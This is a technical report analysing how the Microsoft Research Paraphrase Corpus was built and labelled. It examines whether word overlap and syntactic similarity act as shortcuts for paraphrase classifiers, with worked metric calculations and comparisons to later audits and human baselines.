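# Word overlap and syntactic similarity as shortcuts in the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus

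## The corpus, the task and what counts as a shortcut

Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean essentially the same thing. Question-answering systems use it to match a new question with one that already has an answer, and summarisers use it to avoid stating a fact twice. It also tests language understanding, because two sentences can mean the same thing with few words in common, or differ in meaning even though nearly all their words match.

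The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) has been a standard English test of paraphrase recognition for two decades. *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases* (Dolan and Brockett, 2005) describes its 5,801 pairs of sentences from online news. Two people judged whether each pair was "semantically equivalent", in a fairly loose sense, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted 3,900 pairs, or 67%. Filters and a classifier that relied largely on shared words had picked the candidate pairs before the judging. Critics of the corpus argue that, because of this selection, a model may be able to score well by comparing surface wording, with little grasp of meaning.

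Researchers use a fixed division of the pairs:

| | Paraphrase pairs | Non-paraphrase pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,753 | 1,323 | 4,076 |
| Test | 1,147 | 578 | 1,725 |

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included MRPC in *GLUE*, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a benchmark that compares models on nine English tasks. MRPC is still in use, and *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) includes it among five GLUE tasks. That paper, like many others, reports results on a validation set of 408 pairs held back from the training data. One pair changes accuracy on this set by about a quarter of a percentage point, and an accuracy near 85% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so small differences between models mean very little.

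### Reading the scores

With paraphrase pairs as the positive class, a model's answers fall into four groups. True positives (TP) are paraphrase pairs it labels correctly, and false negatives (FN) are paraphrase pairs it labels as non-paraphrases. True negatives (TN) are non-paraphrase pairs it labels correctly, and false positives (FP) are non-paraphrase pairs it labels as paraphrases. The usual scores all come from these four counts.

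- Accuracy is the share of all pairs that the model labels correctly: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).
- Recall on paraphrases is TP / (TP + FN). Recall on non-paraphrases is TN / (TN + FP).
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of the model's "paraphrase" answers that are right.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall on paraphrases, which works out as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
- Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for each class.
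- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)). It runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives 0 whatever the class balance.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) found that the name "macro F1" is also used for a second formula, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. Scores from the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

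A constant baseline that labels every pair a paraphrase, without using the sentences, gets all 1,147 paraphrase pairs in the test set right and all 578 non-paraphrase pairs wrong. Its accuracy and precision are both 1,147 / 1,725, or 66.5%, and its recall on paraphrases is 100%. Its F1 is 2,294 / (2,294 + 578), or 79.9 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. GLUE's leaderboard averages accuracy and F1, which would give the baseline a score of 73.2.

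The F1 is high because its formula leaves out true negatives, as Chicco and Jurman (2020) point out in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*. With non-paraphrases as the positive class, the same rule's F1 drops to 0, so its macro F1 is 39.9. Its MCC is strictly undefined because the formula gives 0/0, but Chicco and Jurman replace the zeros in the confusion matrix with a small number and show that the MCC approaches 0 as that number shrinks.

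Two old systems show how much this matters in practice. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, tried a rule that accepts a pair as a paraphrase if few enough word edits turn one sentence into the other. Wan, Dras and colleagues (2006), in *Using Dependency-Based Features to Take the “Para-farce” out of Paraphrase*, trained a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, on measures of overlap and length. In the table below, both systems' MCC and macro F1 values, and the edit rule's recall on non-paraphrases, are calculated from the published figures. Wan and colleagues lost 42 test pairs to parsing problems, so their row covers slightly fewer pairs.

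| | Accuracy | F1 | Macro F1 | MCC | Recall on paraphrases | Recall on non-paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | 66.5 | 79.9 | 39.9 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Edit-distance rule (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis) | 69.0 | 78.8 | 61 | 0.25 | 86 | 35 |
| Overlap classifier (Wan and colleagues) | 75.6 | 83 | 69 | 0.41 | 90 | 46 |

The edit-distance rule has a lower F1 than using no rule at all, although it is plainly not worse. The overlap classifier has an F1 of 83 but correctly labels fewer than half of the non-paraphrase pairs. Such a large gap between its recall on paraphrases and its recall on non-paraphrases means that its decisions are skewed towards the paraphrase label.

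Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC over accuracy and F1 in every field. Opitz has reservations, because MCC changes with the mix of classes in the test set and an extra error can sometimes raise it. When there are few classes, Opitz suggests also reporting the recall for each, since recall carries over better to data with a different mix. This is probably the most useful advice for MRPC. A model that accepts pairs too readily because their words match will have low recall on non-paraphrases, and a single overall score can hide this.

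### Measuring overlap

Word overlap is the share of words that two sentences have in common, but the share depends on which sentence one divides by. Wan and colleagues use both versions, dividing the number of shared words by the length of the first sentence and then by the length of the second. (They call the results precision and recall, by analogy with the scores above.)

Das and Smith (2009), in *Paraphrase Identification as Probabilistic Quasi-Synchronous Recognition*, give an example from MRPC's training set that the raters called a paraphrase pair. One sentence has 18 words: "Revenue in the first quarter of the year dropped 15 percent from the same ...". The other repeats all 18 after seven more, "With the scandal hanging over Stewart's company". Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the overlap is 18/18, or 100%, of the shorter sentence and 18/25, or 72%, of the longer one. Jaccard similarity,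 which divides the number of distinct words the sentences share by the number of distinct words across both, is 15/21, or 71%.

N-gram overlap applies the same division to runs of n consecutive words. The shorter revenue sentence contains 17 two-word runs, all of which recur among the 24 in the longer one. The overlap is therefore 100% for the shorter sentence and 71% for the longer, close to the figures for single words, because the shared words are in the same order. The measures differ more when the order changes. "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" share all of their words, 75% of their two-word runs and none of their three-word runs.

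Syntactic similarity is usually measured by dependency overlap. A program called a parser links each word to the word it grammatically depends on, such as a subject to its verb. The overlap is the number of links that occur in both sentences divided by the number of links in one of them. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis give an example of why this can help. "Israel was established in 1979" appears word for word inside a longer sentence about the National Institute for Psychobiology in Israel, but Israel is the subject of the verb only in the short sentence.

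Dependency overlap is less purely syntactic than its name suggests, because a link counts as shared only if both of its words match. It therefore cannot be high where word overlap is low. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of dependencies in English join neighbouring words, which makes them hard to tell from two-word runs. When they replaced n-gram features with dependency features in their classifier, accuracy stayed at 75%. They also discarded the labels on the links, so "lawyer" and "author" both attach to "saved" in the same way, and the two sentences about them have a dependency overlap of 100%.

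### When a surface feature becomes a shortcut

Overlap and length difference are surface features, which a program can compute from the sentences' strings or parses without representing their meaning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. By extension, a shortcut feature predicts the label within a dataset but does not determine whether two sentences mean the same thing. The field uses the term loosely, and *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) criticizes papers for often referring to such "spurious correlations" without defining them.

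For some pairs in MRPC, word overlap is a poor guide to whether the sentences are paraphrases. Das and Smith quote a paraphrase pair about potential jurors filling in a questionnaire. The sentences share six words, which make up half of one sentence and a third of the other. In a non-paraphrase pair, both sentences quote Gehman saying "there were a number of bureaucratic and administrative missed signals". Each sentence has 19 words and shares 13 of them (68%) with the other. Das and Smith's overlap model classified the Gehman pair as a paraphrase, while their model based on aligning parse trees classified it correctly.

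A good model may still use word overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, from features that a model needs but cannot rely on alone, such as a negation word. Word overlap is much closer to the second kind. It is not strictly necessary, since some paraphrases share hardly any words, but comparing two sentences involves noticing which words they share. The paper found that removing needed features from a model's representation significantly hurt performance. Sensitivity to overlap is therefore a problem only when overlap outweighs evidence that the meanings differ.

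### Three claims that need different evidence

Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*, state the usual criticism that MRPC's pairs have very similar syntax and high n-gram overlap, which causes models to make skewed decisions. They credit the point to Das and Smith, who said something different. Das and Smith thought it unsurprising that a support vector machine does well on MRPC, since Dolan and Brockett had used one with similar features and a deliberately skewed threshold to choose the pairs. Das and Smith were describing skew in how the corpus was built, while Chen and colleagues describe skew in the decisions of models that learn from it.

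This mistake is easy to make because the criticism combines three claims. The weakest is that overlap predicts MRPC's labels. Researchers can test this claim about the data by comparing overlap between the classes or by training classifiers on surface features alone. *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders* (2022), for instance, found lower Jaccard overlap in MRPC's non-paraphrase pairs than in its paraphrase pairs.

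A model can use word overlap as a shortcut only if overlap differs between the two classes. *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases* (2017) criticizes MRPC for an "artificial bias toward sentences with high n-gram overlap", but high overlap across the whole corpus tends to make the shortcut less useful. If every pair had the same overlap, however high, overlap would not help a model tell the classes apart.

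The direct way to test whether models trained on MRPC use overlap is to alter the input, by shuffling or replacing words, and see whether the answer changes. A predictive cue in the data is not enough to show that a model relies on it, as Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) demonstrate in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On a standard dataset, a model that saw only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, against 91% for a model that saw both. They then edited the context in 600 examples from two datasets so that the correct answer changed. The full model was right at least 75% of the time in seven of the eight kinds of edit, though only 42% in the eighth. It had mostly learned to use the context, even though the second sentence alone often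 predicted the answer. Data that appears free of such cues may also still contain shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), adding a single word from the first sentence was enough to solve 15% of the examples that had looked free of them.

The claim that matters most in practice is that these models fail where overlap is misleading. The evidence comes from challenge sets, which are test pairs built so that the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. A model can use overlap and still pass if it also uses other information, or fail for unrelated reasons, such as a lack of similar sentences in its training data. Retraining can help identify the cause: if the same model passes after training on data in which overlap no longer correlates with the label, the original data probably caused the failure.

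### Two meanings of "syntactic shortcut"

Writers use "syntactic shortcut" for two different behaviors. A model might treat similar sentence structure as a sign of similar meaning, or it might ignore word order and compare the sentences as bags of words. The two nearly exclude each other, because in English a model cannot recover sentence structure without attending to word order.

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) bring out the contrast with 94 base sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and four variants of each. The last two columns below show the answer a model would give if it strictly followed each shortcut.

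| Variant | Same meaning as the base? | Going by structure | Going by shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | Yes | Yes | No |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Yes | No | Yes |
| The author saved the lawyer | No | Yes | Yes |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | No | No | No |

Denning and colleagues compared how four language models, including BERT and Llama 2, represented these sentences internally. The similarity between representations depended mostly on sentence structure and little on who saved whom, whereas human ratings did reflect who saved whom. Some individual components of the models also reflected these roles. None of the models had been trained to identify paraphrases, so the result shows that a structural shortcut is possible, but not what a model learns from MRPC. The natural test for the bag-of-words shortcut is to shuffle the words,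 which *Out of Order* (2020) did with models trained on several GLUE tasks, including MRPC.

In the third row of the table, where "lawyer" and "author" are swapped, both shortcuts give the same wrong answer, so a model that fails on swapped pairs could be using either one. Distinguishing them requires a pair that keeps the words but changes the structure, such as the passive in the second row or a shuffled sentence.

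## How the sentence pairs were chosen from the news

Two sentences picked at random from the news almost never mean the same thing, so raters would have to read a huge number of pairs to find a few thousand paraphrases. Dolan and Brockett avoided this by starting with online articles that a program had grouped into clusters by topic. Their collection covered two years of news and had 32,408 clusters, containing about 9.5 million sentences. They narrowed this collection down in four steps.

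| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Pair sentences within a cluster, by similar wording or by position in the article | 13,127,938 |
| Keep only articles with a known author, and apply four filters | 49,375 |
| Keep the pairs that a classifier accepts as likely paraphrases | 20,574 |
| Draw pairs at random for human judgment | 5,801 |

### Finding candidate pairs

A pair could enter the database in two ways. The first required similar wording, measured by Levenshtein distance (or edit distance), the number of word edits that turn one sentence into the other. The distance had to be above 1 and at most 20, and the shorter sentence had to be more than 66% as long as the longer one. The second ignored wording but required both sentences to be among the first three in their articles, where journalists usually summarise the story, and the shorter to be more than half as long as the longer.

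*Unsupervised Construction of Large Paraphrase Corpora* (Dolan, Quirk and Brockett, 2004) had compared early versions of both methods. With a maximum distance of 12, the edit-distance method gave 139,000 pairs. Their sentences averaged 18.6 words but were only about 5 edits apart, so most pairs were minor rewrites. Pairing the first two sentences of each article gave 214,000 pairs with much more varied wording but also much more noise. In one pair, the first sentence was about a surgeon who should have spent the day operating and the second was about a surgeon suspended from work over a bowl of soup. Raters accepted only 118 of 448 sampled pairs (26.3%) as paraphrases and judged about 40% unrelated.

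For MRPC, Dolan and Brockett also wanted to credit every sentence to its author. They could identify authors and copyright holders for 61,618 articles, and they took at most one sentence from each. Together with the filters, these limits cut the number of pairs by a factor of about 266. They say the author requirement greatly reduced the data, and that they do not know how it affected the kinds of paraphrase the corpus covers.

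### What the filters allow

A pair had to pass four filters:

- Each sentence has 5 to 40 words.
- The two sentences share at least three words.
- The shorter sentence is at least 66.6% as long as the longer one.
- The bag-of-words distance between them is at least 8.

The bag-of-words distance between two sentences is the number of distinct words that appear in only one of them. If A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two sentences, the distance is |A| + |B| − 2|A ∩ B|, where |A ∩ B| is the number of shared words. If each sentence has 20 distinct words and they share k of them, the distance is 40 − 2k. A distance of at least 8 therefore means that k is at most 16, and the second filter requires k to be at least 3.

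| Distinct words in each sentence | Fewest shared | Most shared | Permitted word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 30% to 60% |
| 20 | 3 | 16 | 15% to 80% |
| 30 | 3 | 26 | 10% to 87% |
| 40 | 3 | 36 | 8% to 90% |

The lower limit removes some real paraphrases. Dolan and colleagues give the example of "There was no chance it would endanger our planet, astronomers said" and "NASA emphasized that there was never danger of a collision". These sentences share only the words "there" and "was", so MRPC's filters would reject them.

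Dolan and Brockett set the upper limit to exclude pairs that differ only in a typing error, a British spelling or an editor's small change. But it also excludes pairs in which a small change reverses the meaning. Adding "not" to a sentence gives a bag-of-words distance of 1, and swapping "lawyer" and "author" in "The lawyer saved the author" gives a distance of 0. A model trained on MRPC therefore gets no training pairs in which one such change is the only difference.

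The paper's main text describes this filter as a bag-of-words distance, but a footnote says that the minimum of 8 applied to Levenshtein distance. If only insertions and deletions count as edits, as Dolan and colleagues describe the measure, the two distances are equal for sentences that repeat no words and have their shared words in the same order. When the order differs, the Levenshtein distance is larger. Under the footnote's version, two sentences could therefore share all their words and still pass if the order was different enough.

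One of the paper's examples fits the footnote better. Both raters accepted "Charles O. Prince, 53, was named as Mr. Weill's successor" as a paraphrase of a sentence that begins "Mr. Weill's longtime confidant" and ends "was named as his successor". The second sentence contains every word of the first and adds only "longtime", "confidant" and "his", so the bag-of-words distance is 3 and the pair should have failed. The Levenshtein distance is 10 (counting punctuation marks and the possessive ending as separate words) because Weill's name moves from the end of the sentence to the front. One example is not enough to establish what the program did, but the upper limits in the table probably hold only for pairs that keep their shared words in order.

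### The classifier and its deliberate bias

To choose among the 49,375 candidates, Dolan and Brockett trained a support vector machine (SVM). It used five kinds of feature:

- String similarity, which covers sentence lengths, the number of shared words, edit distance and bag-of-words distance.
- Related word forms, such as "orbit" and "orbital", from a list of 95,422 pairs.
- Synonyms and broader terms from WordNet, a dictionary database, in a list of 314,924 pairs.
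- Synonyms from the Encarta thesaurus, in a list of 125,054 pairs.
- Summary features, such as how often each kind of match occurred.

The word lists let the SVM accept paraphrases with different wording, but they may not have had much influence. In *Support Vector Machines for Paraphrase Identification and Corpus Construction*, Brockett and Dolan tested a similar SVM by giving the pairs it selected to a program that learns which words correspond across two sentences. With all features, that program's error rate on non-identical words was 24.7%. Removing the word lists, singly or together, raised it to between 25.2% and 25.6%. Brockett and Dolan concluded that features such as edit distance "still play a major role". This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because none of the runs removed the string features.

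The SVM learned from 10,000 other pairs, which two annotators had labelled more strictly than MRPC's raters would. A pair counted as a non-paraphrase if one sentence had a clause with no counterpart in the other, or if the annotators disagreed. This left 2,968 paraphrases and 7,032 non-paraphrases. By that standard, MRPC's paraphrase pair about a 15 percent drop in revenue would have been a non-paraphrase, because one sentence has an extra opening phrase.

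Dolan and Brockett then deliberately skewed the SVM's output probabilities towards "over-identification", so that it would accept too many pairs as paraphrases. They did this because a corpus for testing paraphrase recognition also needs non-paraphrases that are hard to reject. The SVM accepted 20,574 pairs, or 42% of the candidates. The 5,801 pairs in MRPC are a random sample of these, and the 1,901 that the raters rejected are in effect the SVM's false positives.

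### Where the high overlap comes from

Dolan and Brockett cite another group's measurement of 0.7 for MRPC's mean word overlap. For two sentences of 20 distinct words each, that would be 14 shared words, close to the upper limit of 16 and far above the lower limit of 3. The filters are unlikely to be the cause of this high overlap, because they allow pairs with very little overlap and the distance filter removes many of the most similar pairs.

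The edit-distance method is a more likely source of the overlap. If only insertions and deletions count, two 20-word sentences at most 20 edits apart must share at least 10 words in the same order. For 30-word sentences, the minimum is 20. Pairs chosen by their position in the article did not have to meet this minimum, but they still had to pass an SVM that used shared words and edit distance. The SVM probably raised the overlap further by rejecting pairs with less similar wording. Dolan and Brockett do not report how many of the final pairs came from each method, or the mean overlap before and after the SVM ran, which would show how much the SVM contributed.

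Dolan and Brockett wrote that the corpus was "far from distributionally neutral" and needed more pairs with different wording. The rule requiring three shared words had excluded a whole class of paraphrases, which they thought were in many ways the most interesting. They also warned that these limitations, along with the corpus's small size, perhaps made it unsuitable for training, and they expected it to be useful mainly for evaluation. The GLUE benchmark later used it for both training and evaluation.

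To remedy this, they proposed that several research groups build corpora with different selection methods and pool them. Systems could then be trained on some of the corpora and tested on others, which would reduce the effect of any one method's bias.

### From a skewed classifier to "skewed decisions"

In 2005, "skew" referred to a setting that Dolan and Brockett chose for their SVM. Later papers, usually citing Das and Smith, used the word for other things.

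Das and Smith correctly described the SVM's output probabilities in 2009 as "skewed towards over-identification". However, they wrote that the 5,801 pairs came from the 49,375 candidates, when the pairs came from the 20,574 candidates that the SVM had accepted. Taken literally, their description would mean that the SVM had no effect on the corpus.

*Extracting Lexically Divergent Paraphrases from Twitter* (Xu, Ritter and colleagues, 2014), which Dolan co-authored, cited Das and Smith for the view that MRPC has too few natural non-paraphrases and that this biases it towards certain models. Non-paraphrases made up about a third of MRPC, against 79% of the Twitter corpus the paper introduced.

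*A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases* attributes the SVM's skew to the corpus. It says that MRPC has "a known deficiency skewed toward over-identification", again citing Das and Smith, and adds that many of its pairs share a lot of n-grams. This wording is confusing, because a corpus does not identify anything and people supplied MRPC's labels. The skew filled the corpus with pairs that the SVM classified as paraphrases.

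By 2020 the claim of skew had changed again and was applied to models that learn from the corpus. Chen and colleagues blamed the pairs' similar syntax and shared n-grams for the models' "skewed decisions". They cite Das and Smith for this, but elsewhere they cite the 2017 paper as their source for MRPC, so its wording may have influenced theirs. They make the claim while describing their datasets and did not design an experiment to test it.

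Syntactic similarity is the shortcut with the weakest basis in how the corpus was made. No filter or SVM feature used a parser. Edit distance favours pairs with similar word order, but *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases* reports an average of 0.53 reorderings per pair in a sample of 100 MRPC paraphrase pairs. A reordering could involve anything from a single word to the whole sentence.

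Chen and colleagues may still be right about the models. The best early evidence for their view comes from Brockett and Dolan, who applied their SVM to 235,061 pairs of opening sentences. It selected 24,588 pairs after training on the 10,000 strictly labelled pairs, and 49,914 after training on MRPC's 4,076 training pairs. The word-matching program's error rate was also higher with MRPC, at 28.3% compared with 24.7%. Brockett and Dolan wrote that MRPC's performance was "skewed to reflect the biases inherent in its original training".

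The experiment shows that training on MRPC can make a classifier accept more pairs, but it does not show that word overlap is the reason. Paraphrases made up 68% of MRPC's training pairs but only 30% of the strictly labelled pairs, and MRPC's raters also accepted looser matches. Either difference could have made the SVM accept more pairs.

### Selection can weaken the link between overlap and the label

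Das and Smith drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same selection process. They believed the non-paraphrases had been chosen for their high overlap, so a model would have to learn to tell mere overlap from paraphrase, which they thought appropriate for the task. They suggested "not paraphrase but deceptively similar on the surface" as a better name for the negative label, and their own model had a separate grammar for generating such sentences.

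Their description needs a small correction, because no step was designed to find non-paraphrases in particular. Both paraphrases and non-paraphrases had to pass the SVM classifier, so both classes ended up with high overlap. This tends to make overlap less useful for telling them apart, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate pairs, and each 20-point increase in word overlap raises the chance that a pair is a paraphrase by 20 points.

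| Word overlap | Candidate pairs | Paraphrases among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 250 | 25 |
| 40% | 250 | 75 |
| 60% | 250 | 125 |
| 80% | 250 | 175 |

Across all the candidates, the correlation between overlap and the label is 0.46. A rule that accepts pairs with at least 60% overlap labels 70% of the candidates correctly, compared with 60% for always answering "non-paraphrase". If a classifier keeps only the 500 pairs in the last two rows, the correlation drops to 0.20, although the chance of a paraphrase still rises by 20 points from one row to the next. Always answering "paraphrase" is right on 60% of these pairs, and no overlap threshold does better.

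The SVM's word lists could further weaken the link between word overlap and paraphrase. A pair with few words in common needed other evidence to be accepted, such as several synonyms, so the accepted low-overlap pairs are more likely to be paraphrases than low-overlap candidates in general.

Even after selection, MRPC's non-paraphrase pairs still have somewhat lower overlap than its paraphrase pairs. But because of how the pairs were selected, high overlap does not necessarily mean that the corpus offers an easy shortcut. Das and Smith could be right that overlap is a poor guide within MRPC, and Chen and colleagues could also be right that models trained on it accept too many similar-looking pairs. About two-thirds of the pairs are paraphrases and nearly all of them look alike, so "paraphrase" is a good default answer for a model in uncertain cases. The model also would not have been trained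 on the near-copies that the filters removed.

### A Turkish corpus built to a similar recipe

*Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (Altinok, 2025) adapted MRPC's method to a collection of about 745,000 Turkish news articles. The filters used the same thresholds but compared the dictionary forms of words, because Turkish words take many different endings. They left about 40,000 candidate pairs, close to Dolan and Brockett's 49,375. The finished corpus has about 1,600 paraphrase pairs and 3,500 non-paraphrase pairs. Paraphrases make up 31% of the corpus, compared with 67% of MRPC. The distribution is therefore close to the reverse of MRPC's, although Altinok calls it "similar to MRPC".

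The filters alone evidently do not guarantee that most pairs are paraphrases. The skewed SVM and the raters' loose standard probably account for much of the majority in the English data, since only 26.3% of the opening-sentence pairs sampled in 2004 were paraphrases. The comparison with the Turkish data is rough, however, because Altinok also required both sentences in a pair to come from the same newspaper and, where possible, the same author. A single newspaper has less reason to report the same fact twice in different words.

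The Turkish corpus also depends on MRPC. Altinok translated MRPC into Turkish and trained a classifier on the translation to sort the candidate pairs. When the classifier was at least 90% confident, the pair provisionally received the classifier's label, subject to random checks. Human annotators prioritized about 1,500 pairs on which the classifier disagreed with a large language model or neither model was confident. If training on MRPC makes a classifier rely too much on word overlap, some of the Turkish labels may have the same bias.

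## What the human labels count as the same meaning

Human raters decided which of the pairs in MRPC, selected by filters and a classifier, were paraphrases. If the raters accepted pairs that merely report the same event in similar words, a model that relies on word overlap will partly match their labels. Its answers would be wrong only under a stricter standard of meaning than the raters used.

### A deliberately loose standard

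Two raters at an outside company judged whether the sentences in each pair meant the same thing "at a high level". Dolan and Brockett report that the two raters agreed on 84% of pairs on average, so a third rater, who settled disagreements, must have decided roughly 930 of the 5,801 labels.

Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.62. Two people who each accepted 67% of pairs at random would agree 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of the time. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement. With the observed agreement of 84%, this is (0.84 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.64, close to the published figure. Dolan and Brockett called the score good, but low enough to show that the task was difficult.

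Under a strict definition, two sentences are paraphrases only if each entails the other. Most of MRPC's paraphrase pairs do not meet this standard. Dolan and Brockett call them "mostly bidirectional entailments", in which one sentence has information that the other lacks or states differently. They thought a strict rule would leave only pairs of almost identical strings, such as two reports of the euro's rise above $1.18 that differ in a few small words.

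The loose standard therefore let in paraphrases with more varied wording. Dolan and Brockett give four sentences about the disease Sudden Oak Death and say that any two of them would have qualified. In one, US scientists have sequenced the genome of a "fungal pathogen". In another, researchers have completed "the genetic blueprint of the blight-causing culprit". Each sentence has 16 distinct words, and they share five (31%), three of which are the name of the disease, so someone who accepts this pair is not judging by word overlap.

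Raters also had to treat a pronoun or other short reference as equivalent to the full form, however different the wording. In one example pair, Colin Powell "brushed off this possibility" in one sentence and "ruled out a non-aggression treaty" in the other. The sentences share only Powell's name and title. The rule makes sense for news, where writers often name something once and then refer back to it, but raters have to assume that "this possibility" is the treaty.

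Beyond a few such rules, raters decided for themselves how much extra or different information was too much. Attempts to make the task more precise failed. When Dolan and Brockett added a checkbox for cases where one sentence fully entailed the other, the raters became frustrated, worked more slowly and agreed less. Listing kinds of syntactic change that should not count against a pair usually made agreement collapse. Dolan and Brockett concluded that the pairs were too idiosyncratic for formal rules. Finer questions probably also gave raters more to disagree about, since two people can both find a pair close enough and still differ on whether one sentence strictly implies the other.

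Raters could agree more often under the loose instructions because they had the same overall impression of similarity, and shared words may have contributed to that impression. Higher agreement therefore does not mean that those labels track meaning better. Dolan and Brockett planned to release the individual judgments, which would let researchers check whether raters disagreed less often about pairs with high word overlap.

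### Details hidden from the raters

Before showing the sentences to the raters, Dolan and Brockett replaced several classes of names and quantities with generic tags. For example, "Tuesday" became a tag for a day and "$10,000" a tag for money. They restored the original text before releasing the corpus, so a model trained on MRPC receives details that the raters could not take into account. In one of the paper's examples of a full paraphrase, Wynn pays "$23.5 million" for a Renoir in one sentence and "$23.5" in the other, presumably because of a typing error. A rater could not have noticed this difference because the tags hid both amounts.

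In *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases*, Liu and Soh (2022) discuss a pair labeled as a paraphrase in the corpus. In the first sentence, "the stock" gained $2.11, about 11 percent, and closed at $21.51. In the second, "PG&E Corp. shares" gained $1.63, or 8 percent, and reached $21.03. Liu and Soh count nine entities (names, dates and quantities) across the pair, of which only Friday and the New York Stock Exchange appear in both sentences. They conclude that the sentences are not paraphrases.

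The raters' instructions explain much of the label. Raters could treat "the stock" as a short reference to PG&E's shares, and the tags hid the dollar amounts. The tags also made the sentences look more alike. In the released text, each sentence has 17 distinct words and shares 10 of them (59%) with the other. With tags for money and days, each has 16 distinct words and shares 11 (69%).

The raters were probably right that both sentences describe the same event. Subtracting the rise from the reported price gives $19.40 in both cases, so the sentences almost certainly report on the same share on the same Friday, one at the close and the other at a different time of day. But they give different prices and different rises. Whether they count as paraphrases depends on whether the standard is the same event or the same facts.

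The labels are not consistent with either standard. In a very similar pair, Microsoft "fell 5 percent before the open to $27.45" in one sentence and "slipped 4.7 percent in after-hours trade to $27.54" in the other. Both falls start from a close of $28.91, but MRPC labels the pair a non-paraphrase. The raters may have rejected it because the trading sessions differ, since the tags would have hidden the prices. A model trained on both pairs gets no clear rule about whether prices have to match.

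### Counting and correcting the mismatches

Liu and Soh searched the whole corpus for such mismatches with a program that recognises names and quantities. They found that 3,016 of the 3,900 paraphrase pairs (77%) had at least one. They blamed the vague instructions and the tags.

They then made a revised corpus, MRPC-R1. If the only mismatch in a pair was a single quantity, such as a sum of money, they copied the value from one sentence into the other and kept the paraphrase label. They corrected 476 pairs this way, checking the most common replacements for mistakes, and say they relabelled the rest as non-paraphrases.

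Their figures do not add up. Correcting 476 of 3,016 pairs leaves 2,540 to relabel, but they report 2,064, which is what remains after subtracting 476 twice. The error could be in the text alone, or another 476 pairs could have kept their labels for a reason that the paper does not give. The difference has a noticeable effect on the balance of the corpus:

| | With 2,064 relabelled | With 2,540 relabelled |
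|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase pairs left | 1,836 | 1,360 |
| Non-paraphrase pairs | 3,965 | 4,441 |
| Share of paraphrases | 32% | 23% |

Liu and Soh give the new ratio of paraphrases to non-paraphrases as approximately 4:8, which fits the first column. But they give the original ratio as approximately 8:5, when 3,900 to 1,901 is closer to 8:4, so their ratios are not a reliable guide to which count is correct. By either count, they changed the label of more than half of the original paraphrase pairs.

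A mismatched entity does not always change the meaning, so the 77% is not an error rate. In one paraphrase pair, one sentence says that a federal magistrate in Fort Lauderdale "ordered him held without bail". The other names the man as Zuccarini and adds that it happened on Wednesday and that Fort Lauderdale is in Florida. A program comparing the entities would find several mismatches, although the sentences do not conflict. Two names can also refer to the same person, as with "Mr. Hussein's daughters" and "Saddam's daughters".

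Liu and Soh's definition requires both sentences to give the same information, so a missing name or day is enough to disqualify a pair. That standard is legitimate, but Dolan and Brockett had deliberately rejected it. The audit would be better evidence of labelling errors if it separated details missing from one sentence, like Zuccarini's name, from details that conflict, like the two PG&E prices. Under the raters' own standard, only pairs with conflicting details are clearly mislabelled, and the raters might have thought even some of those conflicts too minor to matter.

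The revision may also have made word overlap more useful for predicting the labels. Liu and Soh measured lexical deviation, which is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity of the two sentences' words in their dictionary forms. They traced the high deviation in MRPC to mismatched entities. Relabelling those pairs moves many low-overlap pairs into the non-paraphrase class, and copying a value from one sentence to the other raises overlap among the remaining paraphrases. On a test designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, models trained on MRPC-R1 did better than models trained on MRPC, but that does not mean the new labels are less closely tied to overlap.

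### Why people score below the models

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured how well people do on the nine GLUE tasks. For MRPC, they collected five crowdworkers' answers to each of 500 random test pairs. The workers had brief instructions and had practised on 20 examples with the correct labels available. Nangia and Bowman scored the majority answers against MRPC's labels and compared the result with the scores of two language models, BERT and BigBird, a BERT variant trained on several tasks at once.

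This report calculates the recall figures below from the paper's accuracy and F1 scores, assuming that 66.5% of the pairs are paraphrases, as in the full test set. The crowdworkers' 500 pairs may have had a slightly different mix, which could move their recall on non-paraphrases by about four points either way.

| | Accuracy | F1 | Recall on paraphrases | Recall on non-paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
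| Constant baseline | 66.5 | 79.9 | 100 | 0 |
| Crowdworkers | 80.8 | 86.3 | 91 | 61 |
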